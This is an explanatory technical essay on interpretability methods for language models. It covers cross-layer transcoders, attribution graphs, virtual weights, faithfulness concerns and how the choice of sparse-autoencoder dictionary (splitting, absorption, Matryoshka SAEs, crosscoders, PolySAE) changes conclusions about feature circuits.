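Training one transcoder per layer creates long chains of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path runs through seven Copenhagen features in a row. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the residual stream's vectors grow with depth, so normalisation shrinks older information unless later blocks keep amplifying it.

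Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) absorbs such a chain into one feature. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

On the Copenhagen prompt, the seven-step chain collapses into features at layer 1. A CLT handles copying by design, so the connections that remain are more likely to be steps in which something changes.

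To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They substitute CLT features for the MLPs, hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values that the original model computed, and add the CLT's errors back as constants. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' own thresholds. The pre-activation of feature $t$ is then an exact sum:

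$$a_t = \sum_s z_s\,w_{s\to t} + \text{contributions from token embeddings and errors}$$

Here $s$ runs over features at earlier layers, at the same token or earlier ones. An attribution graph shows each term as an edge.

In an example with invented numbers, features A and B fire at two earlier tokens, A on "Dallas" with an activation of 4 and B on "capital" with an activation of 2. Feature C, at the last token, promotes "Austin". One attention head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.5, and A's decoder direction, after passing through that head, has a dot product of 1.2 with C's encoder direction. Another head gives "capital" a weight of 1. B writes to two MLP outputs that this second head reads, and the corresponding dot products are 0.9 and 0.5. The normalisation before C divides everything by 2.

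| Source | Calculation | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|
| A ("Dallas") | 4 × 0.5 × 1.2 / 2 | 1.2 |
| B ("capital") | 2 × 1 × (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 | 1.4 |
| Token embeddings | given | −0.4 |
| Errors | given | 0.3 |
| Pre-activation | sum | 2.5 |

If C's threshold is 1, it fires at 2.5. Removing A leaves 1.3 and removing B leaves 1.1, so C still fires if only one is removed, but removing both switches it off.

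On another prompt, the first head might give "Dallas" an attention weight of only 0.1. The weight from A to C would then fall from 0.3 to 0.06, although none of the matrices had changed. Attribution graphs are therefore only locally linear, because the weights in the sum apply to a single prompt. The sum is exact by construction, since the error terms account for whatever the features miss.

Because pre-activations are sums, some features can't arise in one step. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" received separate contributions from the first and the second number. The pre-activations would have to satisfy

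$$a(1{+}4) + a(2{+}3) = a(1{+}3) + a(2{+}4)$$

Suppose a feature for sums ending in 5 were computed directly from features for the two numbers, as a weighted sum followed by a threshold. If it fired on both 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, it would also have to fire on 2 + 2 or 3 + 3, because the two pairs of sums have the same total input. The replacement model therefore needs an intermediate layer of features that respond to particular pairs. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of these fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. Each step is a weighted sum followed by a threshold, but the feature for the final sum has no linear decomposition into features for the two numbers.

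### How closely the replacement matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the largest CLT for 18L replaces all MLPs, without the error terms, the most likely next token matches the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test uses only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different. Errors also compound, since each layer receives the slightly wrong output of earlier layers.

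Even when the local model reproduces the output exactly, errors can make up much of the explanation. In one example graph for 18L, the CLT has a completeness score of 0.80, meaning that most of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score, which measures influence along whole paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, is 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the completeness score is 0.78 and the replacement score is 0.37. The replacement score falls much further because a path has to avoid errors at every step, and per-layer transcoders need more steps. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all nodes at the scrambled tokens were errors, so the graph could not be used to trace where the model's refusal came from.

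The local model's response to changes is a better test of its mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence in the graphs. They also perturbed the local model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine of 0.8 has an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ whatever its length, so most of the error at that layer comes from the prediction's direction. The two changes differ considerably more after several layers, especially in size.

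Many of the intervention experiments are only partly independent of the graphs they test. With attention patterns frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because the edge and the experiment both use the same fixed product of decoder and encoder directions. The experiments are informative mainly because they test whether the change then spreads to further features and to the output as the graph predicts.

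Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and used it to repeat one such experiment on Gemma 2 2B. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found Texas features on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". They multiplied these features by −4 and set the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland to ten times their original activations. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which suggests that later layers use the state to find its capital. But these activations are far from ordinary, and the result is better evidence for the order of the steps than for the size of any weight. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly large changes, and suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

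*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders on the difference that fine-tuning for reasoning makes to a model's MLP computation, instead of replacing whole MLPs. The researchers used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words, such as "wait", to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapter shortened responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. The features therefore affect the reasoning model itself, but removing them as a group doesn't test the linear connections between them.

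### From one prompt to all prompts

A strict account of how features combine requires weights that are the same on every prompt. The virtual weights between transcoder features are constant, but they include many connections that have no effect on ordinary text, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. With millions of features in a residual stream of a few thousand dimensions, almost every encoder direction overlaps slightly with almost every decoder direction.

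Chance alone can produce large weights. Suppose the stream has 2,000 dimensions, and one downstream encoder direction is compared with 10 million random decoder directions, all of length 1. A typical virtual weight is about 0.02, but about 40 exceed 0.1, so a real connection of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance. In 18L, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connect features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. An attribution graph avoids this problem by including only features that are active on the prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this was their group's main reason for studying such graphs.

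One remedy is to study a narrow task. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the Haiku features that fire on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems, most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5.

For general text, they weight each connection by how often the two features fire together. With $V_{ji}$ for the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, the adjusted weight is

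$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ji}$$

The fraction is the upstream feature's average activation, with each token weighted by how strongly the downstream feature fires on it. The virtual weight is multiplied by this average. If two features have a virtual weight of 0.5 but never fire together, the result is 0. If the virtual weight is 0.1 and the weighted average is 3, the result is 0.3. For a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections.

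The adjustment also removes some real connections. If a "Paris" feature completely suppresses a feature for other city names, the two never fire together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure handles inhibition badly. They also find that many tiny virtual weights become large after the adjustment, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on which features happen to occur together. The results of a regression depend on co-occurrence in the same way.

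Another reason size is a poor guide is that helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude, according to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread on a trained transformer. A large weight can therefore be interference while a small one is part of an important circuit. Two measures proposed in the Thread are based on a weight's function instead. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight affects what the model computes, and helpfulness is the change in training loss when researchers delete that weight alone. Researchers can measure helpfulness only for a subset of weights.

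Virtual weights also omit links that pass through attention heads. The strength of those links depends on the attention pattern, which the replacement model copies from the original model.

Holding attention fixed makes the features combine linearly, but it can leave the most important step unexplained. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph for Haiku has an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the option's label without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

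### Training features to have few parents

Instead of filtering virtual weights after training, *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* trains a replacement for Pythia-70M in which every feature has a limited set of upstream parents. The project uses CLTs for the MLP outputs and SAEs for the attention outputs. A learned mask $M$, whose entries are 0 or 1, decides which virtual weights remain. Leaving out biases, attention and normalisation, the features obey

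$$z^{\text{down}} = \sigma\bigl((M\odot V)\,z^{\text{up}}\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and $\sigma$ selects the active features. Two features are either connected on every input or on none. The Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues are less restrictive, because a feature there can have different important parents on each token. The mask can also keep negative weights, so it doesn't discard inhibition automatically.

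During training, the dictionaries run in two modes. In ordinary mode, they read the original model's activations. In sparse mode, each feature receives only the contributions of its permitted parents, layer after layer. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- the reconstruction error in ordinary mode;
- the reconstruction error in sparse mode;
- a faithfulness loss that ties the sparse mode to the ordinary one;
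- a penalty on the number of connections.

Without the first and third losses, sparse mode could learn to produce the right activations in a different way, and early errors would make later layers hard to train.

The FVU falls as the median number of connections per live feature rises, but it remains high even with every connection allowed. This is partly because standard dictionaries of this size already reconstruct Pythia-70M poorly, and partly because sparse mode drops the reconstruction errors, so mistakes build up from layer to layer. Many features also die, meaning they never fire on about a million test tokens. Each dictionary has 4,096 features for 512-dimensional activations, so if fewer than 12.5% are alive, it has fewer usable features than the activations have dimensions. About as many features die in ordinary mode as in standard dictionaries, which suggests a general training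 problem, but more die in sparse mode.

The connections are partly interpretable. A feature for biographies, especially passages about education, has parents that respond to similar text, and these have parents for words such as "university". A feature for two or three of an object, as in "three apples", has a parent that fires on a related but different pattern, "multi-" and "double-". The mask couldn't shorten the formula with 169 parents because the upstream dictionary has no single feature for "of".

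The count of connections also understates what a feature receives, because every feature still gets a direct, unmasked contribution from all 512 dimensions of the original vector at the start of the network. A feature with five parents could get much of its input from that vector.

The researcher describes the results as vaguely reasonable and says they hardly changed his view of the approach. He doubts that the connections offer much more insight than the largest virtual weights between standard SAEs, though he did not compare the two, and he expects a clear gain only for features with fewer than about 20 connections. The experiment shows that training can impose fixed, limited connections on a small model. His caution is fair, though, because the reconstructions are too poor to tell whether Pythia-70M's own features depend on so few others.

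### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A more serious objection is that a transcoder can reconstruct the model's outputs perfectly without using the model's mechanism, just as two algorithms can sort the same list correctly by different steps. Olah (2025) calls this issue mechanistic faithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the CLT training objective favours a particular mistake, which is to collapse a computation with several steps into a single step.

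The demonstration uses a toy network whose mechanism the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs $a, b, c, d$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines them:

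$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The output $i$ is 1 only if the two inputs in each pair differ. Per-layer transcoders recover both steps of this computation. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reconstructs both layers perfectly, but it uses no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features act as a lookup table. Four of them detect the four input combinations that make the output 1 and write the final output directly.

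The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty for a feature depends on the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt4 = 2$. If four separate features each write one of those vectors, the lengths add up to 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the extra decoders add no penalty.

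The same researchers found signs of this in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders the contribution accumulated roughly evenly with depth. Skipped steps would produce both patterns. But a CLT is meant to merge chains of copies into their earliest member, which would also shift activity towards the first layers, so these patterns alone don't show whether steps were legitimately merged or are missing.

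Their most specific case is Gemma's prediction of "sell" in the text of the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders contain late features that fire on lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. Suppressing these features changes the prediction to "selling", and has a similar effect on an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. The features fired on 11 of 20 other prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 controls. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph connects the prediction mainly to features in the first two layers and looks like pure memorisation. The interventions are evidence that the model uses a general verb mechanism. However, the true circuit is unknown, and the researchers accept that the CLT's graph might be accurate for the licence while the per-layer transcoders add spurious structure.

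One reply to the toy example is that a single layer could have computed the same function, so the difference may not matter. On the 16 permitted inputs, it doesn't. An idealised version of the lookup table makes the difference visible elsewhere. It adds up

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\bigr)$$

over the four choices of signs, and it agrees with the original on all 16 inputs. Now set $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$. The original computes $e=2$ and $i=1$, while the lookup table gives 0. An intervention separates them even on a permitted input. With $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, deleting $e$ between the layers changes the original's output from 1 to 0. The lookup table's output stays at 1, because it never reads $e$.

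Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a CLT has a different causal structure from the model. On the Copenhagen prompt, per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the CLT graph can't show. But in Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests on 18L, CLTs predicted the directions of changes about as accurately as per-layer transcoders did, which would be surprising if CLTs alone skipped many important steps. These scores are averages, however, and could hide a missing step in a particular circuit.

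Several changes to training might help. One is to penalise each layer's decoder direction separately, which removes the reduced penalty for writing to many layers. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this barely changed how active features were distributed over the layers. Another is to let features write only to the next few layers. Olah explores Jacobian matching, in which the replacement has to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs. This would reveal the shortcut in the toy network, because when both conditions hold, the original output has a slope of 1 with respect to $e$, while the lookup table has a slope of 0.

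An explanation can be unfaithful even without a replacement model. Some researchers train language models in which most weights are zero, then prune them to find small circuits in the models themselves. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of this approach and gives four lines of evidence that the pruned circuits misrepresent the model. It warns that selecting circuits only for small size and good task performance can produce misleading explanations.

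A replacement model with small errors and few connections would show that some set of features, combined by weighted sums and thresholds, can imitate the network on the tested text. It would not show that the network's own features decompose that way, because the toy network and its lookup table pass the same test using different steps. That conclusion also requires the original network to respond to interventions, including those on intermediate steps, as the replacement predicts. For current CLTs, the agreement is reasonable over one layer but gets worse over several, so their linear accounts are more credible for a single step than for a long chain.

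## How the choice of dictionary changes the answer

The weights in all of these tests connect one particular dictionary to another. If a researcher retrains either SAE with a different size, sparsity or objective, the weights can change even though the language model hasn't. A later-layer feature that looked like a copy of an earlier-layer one may then look like a sum of many earlier-layer features or a nonlinear function of them.

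### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. A feature for punctuation marks, for example, may become separate features for full stops, commas and question marks. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing on some of its cases, because narrower features fire on them instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" and measured the effect on a spelling task in which a model must name the first letter of a word.

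One SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that fires on words that start with S. As a classifier for such words, it has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but on "short", a feature for that specific word fires instead. The cosine between the "short" feature's decoder direction and a "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the first, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Ablating it greatly weakens the model's preference for the correct letter. The ablation has no significant effect once the "starts with S" component is removed from the feature's direction.

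The sparsity penalty encourages absorption, in which a feature for a specific word includes the direction of a more general feature, and the general feature stays off for that word. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that the reconstruction for the word "short" is $s + t$. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, add 2 to the penalty. A single feature with direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ and activation $\sqrt2$ gives the same reconstruction but adds only about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where a single narrow feature dominates.

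Absorption can turn a plain copy into a long formula. Suppose a later dictionary has a "starts with S" feature that fires at 1 on every such word. If the earlier dictionary has the same feature, the formula has one term with a weight of 1. Now suppose that "short" and $n$ other words have absorbed their share of the earlier feature, and that each word's own feature fires at 5. The formula becomes

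$$z_{\text{later}} = z_{\text{S}} + 0.2\,z_{\text{short}} + 0.2\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_{\text{word }k}$$

Splitting has turned one connection into $n + 2$, although the model still only carries the information forward. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* reports a feature with 169 upstream connections, a real example of how splitting lengthens a formula.

A sparsity penalty on the weights may then remove the small terms. For example, with $n = 19$ and a million tokens, the general feature might fire at 1 on 20,000 tokens and each of the 20 word features at 5 on 50 tokens. A Lasso penalty of $\lambda = 600$ would lower the general feature's weight by only 0.015, but it would lower each word feature's weight by 0.24, which is enough to set all 20 to zero. The remaining one-term formula has an $R^2$ of 0.95 and looks like a nearly perfect copy, but it predicts zero on all 20 words.

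If absorption in the later dictionary leaves the later feature with a gap at "short" that the earlier feature doesn't have, the formula needs a negative weight on the earlier "short" feature. The result has the form "A and not B", like the formula that Riggs and colleagues found for "said" without a preceding quotation. Such a formula may describe a rule that the model follows or a gap that the later SAE introduced.

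Splitting can also make a relation look more linear than it is. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary grows, features keep splitting until one optimal solution has a separate feature for every data point. On those data, any later feature is an exact weighted sum of the earlier ones, where the weight for each data point is the later activation divided by the earlier one. This formula is a lookup table and can't predict anything on new text. A higher $R^2$ from a wider upstream dictionary is therefore evidence of linearity only if the formulas stay short and the fit holds on held-out text.

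### Two dictionaries for the same layer

Features can decompose into other features even at the same layer, where no computation separates them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compare SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer, including eight for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that range from 768 to 98,304 features. Their first method, SAE stitching, inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature is novel, meaning the smaller dictionary lacked its information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the feature duplicates existing content, so they replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE with it. To avoid testing every combination, they treat a GPT-2 feature as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

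*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features are novel. The rest represent content similar to the smaller dictionary's, but more sparsely. Some of these resemble several features from the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger SAE has combined concepts.

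The second method, the meta-SAE, tests this by training an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions. A feature for "Einstein" decomposes into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The components resemble features from smaller SAEs. Researchers look for the same kind of decomposition between layers, but here the features and their components all describe a single layer.

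An example from Leask and colleagues illustrates the problem for cross-layer tests. A model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE learns six features, such as "blue" and "square". A large one learns nine, such as "blue square", because then only one feature has to fire for each object. Suppose the next layer's activation is identical, so the model has computed nothing in between, and all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common.

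If the earlier layer has the small dictionary and the later layer has the large one, "blue square" is a logical AND of "blue" and "square". The best affine fit has an $R^2$ of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.5 when $p = 1/3$, and an analyst might conclude that the layer computes conjunctions. If the dictionaries are swapped, "blue" is exactly the sum of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", so $R^2$ is 1. Comparing decoder directions gives another answer, because the direction for "blue square" is a sum of those for "blue" and "square".

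A same-layer control would separate the effects of dictionary choice from the model's computation. Suppose the test predicts a later dictionary of 24,576 features from an earlier one of 6,144. For the control, a researcher would train another dictionary of 24,576 features at the earlier layer, with the same sparsity and objective, and predict it from the same 6,144 features. Any nonlinearity in this control comes from the SAEs, because both dictionaries encode the same activations. If three of the 6,144 features explain 60% of a typical target feature's variance across layers and 62% within the layer, the cross-layer result is little evidence about the network. If the figures are 60% and 90%, the computation between the layers probably matters. Repeating the control with different random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance.

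### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries together. Bussmann and colleagues require the first $m$ features to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of $m$. Apart from an auxiliary term, they minimise

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Bigl\lVert h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i\le m} z_i d_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Suppose a small nested dictionary contains a "starts with S" feature but no "short" feature. Reconstructing the word "short" requires $s + t$, so the dictionary's squared error is 1 if "starts with S" fires and 2 if it doesn't. "Starts with S" therefore has to keep firing on "short", and the later "short" feature only has to supply $t$. In the earlier example, this would restore the single connection.

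For a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features included one for female words. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE made the same kind of error, called absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features with little overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction.

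An independent comparison is less favourable on other measures. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) train several kinds of SAE with 16,384 features and use the single best feature as a classifier on six text datasets.

| Model | F1, ordinary | F1, Matryoshka | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 65.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 64.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
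| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 1.58 | 1.69 |

The "ordinary" SAEs here use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features across a batch. Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs do better on such classification tests, but these results don't show an advantage. All the F1 values also need some caution, because a classifier that always answers yes has an F1 of 67 if the two classes are equally common.

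*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels either. A linear formula between two Matryoshka dictionaries may be easier to read, but it still needs the same-layer control.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give each feature a separate encoder and decoder direction at every layer but a single activation:

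$$z = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^\ell h^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat h^\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^\ell z + b_{\text{dec}}^\ell$$

A crosscoder can represent a persistent feature once instead of once per layer, so the question no longer includes whether a feature decomposes into its own copy in an earlier layer. Suppose two features persist over five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features and many edges that represent only persistence, while an ideal crosscoder needs three features and two edges.

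In this basic form, a feature reads from later layers as well as earlier ones, so it can't be placed clearly upstream or downstream of other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also train causal variants, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, as in a cross-layer transcoder.

Preliminary results for an 18-layer model help explain why direction matching finds too few copies. Most features' decoder directions are much more stable across layers than chance, but they still drift substantially, even where the feature remains strong. So a feature can fire on the same tokens at two layers while its decoder directions at those layers have low cosine similarity.

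Another variant takes the residual stream before an MLP as input and reconstructs both that activation and the MLP's output. Some of its features are present only before the MLP, some only in the MLP's output, and some in both. Newly computed features often represent a more abstract concept than their strongest inputs. For example, one fires on words that indicate uniqueness, and its inputs fire on particular such words, like "special" and "exceptional". This resembles the "former", "old" and "young" formula from Pythia-70M, but comes from a different kind of dictionary. However, the observation is anecdotal, and Lindsey and colleagues don't measure how well a fixed weighted sum fits.

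A crosscoder may also rely on fewer layers than its weights suggest. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, set one layer's input to zero at a time and measure the average relative change $S^\ell$ in a feature's activation. Their functional coherence score is

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell}$$

With eight layers, the score $c$ is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.6 for two layers and 0.03 for each of the other six, $c$ is about 2. Standard crosscoders on Pythia-410M also average about 2, but the same score exceeds 7 when computed from decoder lengths.

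The low functional coherence doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn cross-layer features, though Demou and colleagues treat it that way. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, reading it at one of them is enough to reconstruct it at all eight, so a dictionary that merges the copies perfectly can still have low functional coherence.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds every feature's weights from a small set of patterns shared across layers. During training, it can also hide each layer's input at random with a probability of 5%. The next table gives the F1 scores for classification with one feature.

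| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

F1 is highest without masking, but functional coherence roughly doubles only with masking. Masking also favours features that the encoder can recover from several layers, and therefore content that persists across layers. The results come from single training runs on eight middle layers of each model.

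### Features that multiply

An ordinary SAE only adds features together when it reconstructs an activation. Koromilas and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive. Their example is "Starbucks", whose meaning isn't a sum of "star" and "coffee". A PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of features to the decoder:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, q_{ij} + \text{products of three features}$$

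Here $q_{ij}$ is the direction that features $i$ and $j$ add when both are active. With 16,384 features there are too many pairs to learn each $q_{ij}$ separately, so PolySAE builds them from a set of shared directions, typically 64.

The choice of dictionary at the earlier layer can change whether a later "Starbucks" feature is linear in earlier features. If an ordinary SAE at the earlier layer has its own "Starbucks" feature, the later one is a copy with a weight of 1. If a PolySAE instead represents the brand as a product of "star" and "coffee", the later feature is nonlinear in the earlier ones. Even the direct path through the residual stream then includes products of features, because the dot product of the reconstruction $\hat h$ with a downstream encoder direction contains terms in $z_iz_j$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are feature activations. The virtual weights between ordinary SAE features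 are fixed because the decoder is assumed only to add features.

PolySAE raises the F1 for one feature by an average of 8 points across 12 combinations of model and SAE type. The evidence that activations contain products is weaker. Reconstruction error falls in only three of the 12 comparisons and rises in seven. Since a PolySAE can set its product terms to zero, a perfectly trained one would never have a higher error than the matching SAE, so the increases must come from training difficulties. Still, if products made up a large part of the activations, the error should have fallen more often. The nonlinear SAE error that Engels and colleagues found doesn't establish that activations contain products, because many kinds of nonlinearity could produce it.

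The strength of PolySAE's interactions is almost uncorrelated with how often two features occur together (r = 0.06), while the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlates strongly with it (r = 0.82). Koromilas and colleagues infer that the interactions capture composition rather than co-occurrence. But covariance depends directly on features being active together, and random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. The researchers also had a language model rate 70,000 of the stronger interactions, and 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. That figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for random pairs.

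To steer GPT-2 Small towards a combined concept, the researchers add the two ordinary directions, $d_i + d_j$, without using the products. With PolySAE, the target word ranks higher than without steering in 230 of 324 cases, and PolySAE outperforms an ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 concepts. This suggests that training with products improves the individual directions, but the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-2 Small itself multiplies features.

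### Adding an adjective can remove features

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) finds that adding adjectives to a noun typically removes between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun. If features simply added up, describing a shovel as yellow would add features for "yellow" and leave the shovel features in place. The paper tests 200 nouns, each in a short sentence with up to five adjectives added, and compares the features active on the noun itself. The loss grows with the number of adjectives and often with depth.

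They apply the same SAE to the preceding layers to check whether a lost feature was present earlier. In middle layers, up to about 60% of the lost features were active upstream, usually on the noun. At the layer where they disappear, about 80% of these have a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few have a strongly negative one. The feature's direction is therefore mostly absent or weak at that point, with little sign of active suppression.

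A formula fitted on bare nouns could fail badly on nouns with adjectives added, because many of its upstream terms may switch off. It would still work if other features took over their contributions, as happens in absorption. But absorption is probably not the main cause of the lost terms, since Matryoshka SAEs show similar losses. With TopK, some losses are unavoidable because a new feature has to displace an old one. In other SAEs, the adjective may change how the model represents the noun, and the experiment can't distinguish this from instability in the dictionary. Either way, adding adjectives is a harder test of a linear formula than more text of the kind used to fit it.

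### What the features still predict and control

These faults affect individual terms much more than totals. The direct contributions of all upstream features to downstream feature $j$ add up to

$$\sum_i (e_j\cdot d_i)\,z_i = e_j\cdot(\hat h - b_{\text{dec}})$$

The right-hand side depends on the reconstruction but not on how the dictionary divides it into features. Two ordinary SAEs with the same reconstruction and the same constant therefore give the same total, regardless of splitting or absorption. In the "starts with S" example, the contributions add up to 1 on every word that starts with S, whether they come from one feature or 21. The combined contribution of a group of related features is therefore more reliable than any single weight.

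The reconstructions preserve most of the model's behaviour. In the 12 ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs that Koromilas and colleagues trained, the recovery score for the model's prediction loss ranges from 0.969 to 0.993, where 1 means full recovery. Small groups of features also predict much better than single ones. The average F1 is between 61 and 76 when the classifier uses one feature, and between 72 and 86 when it uses five. We would expect this if SAEs often divide a concept among a few features that a short weighted sum can recombine.

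Whole sets of features also carry usable information. When Bolik and colleagues group 30,000 text snippets by the overlap of their active features, they often find coherent topics, such as political conferences. SHIFT's edit of the gender-biased classifier also worked, and it didn't require the removed features to be the only correct way to divide up the activation. In the "short" example, ablation found the feature that carried the spelling information, although nothing in the feature's label suggested it.

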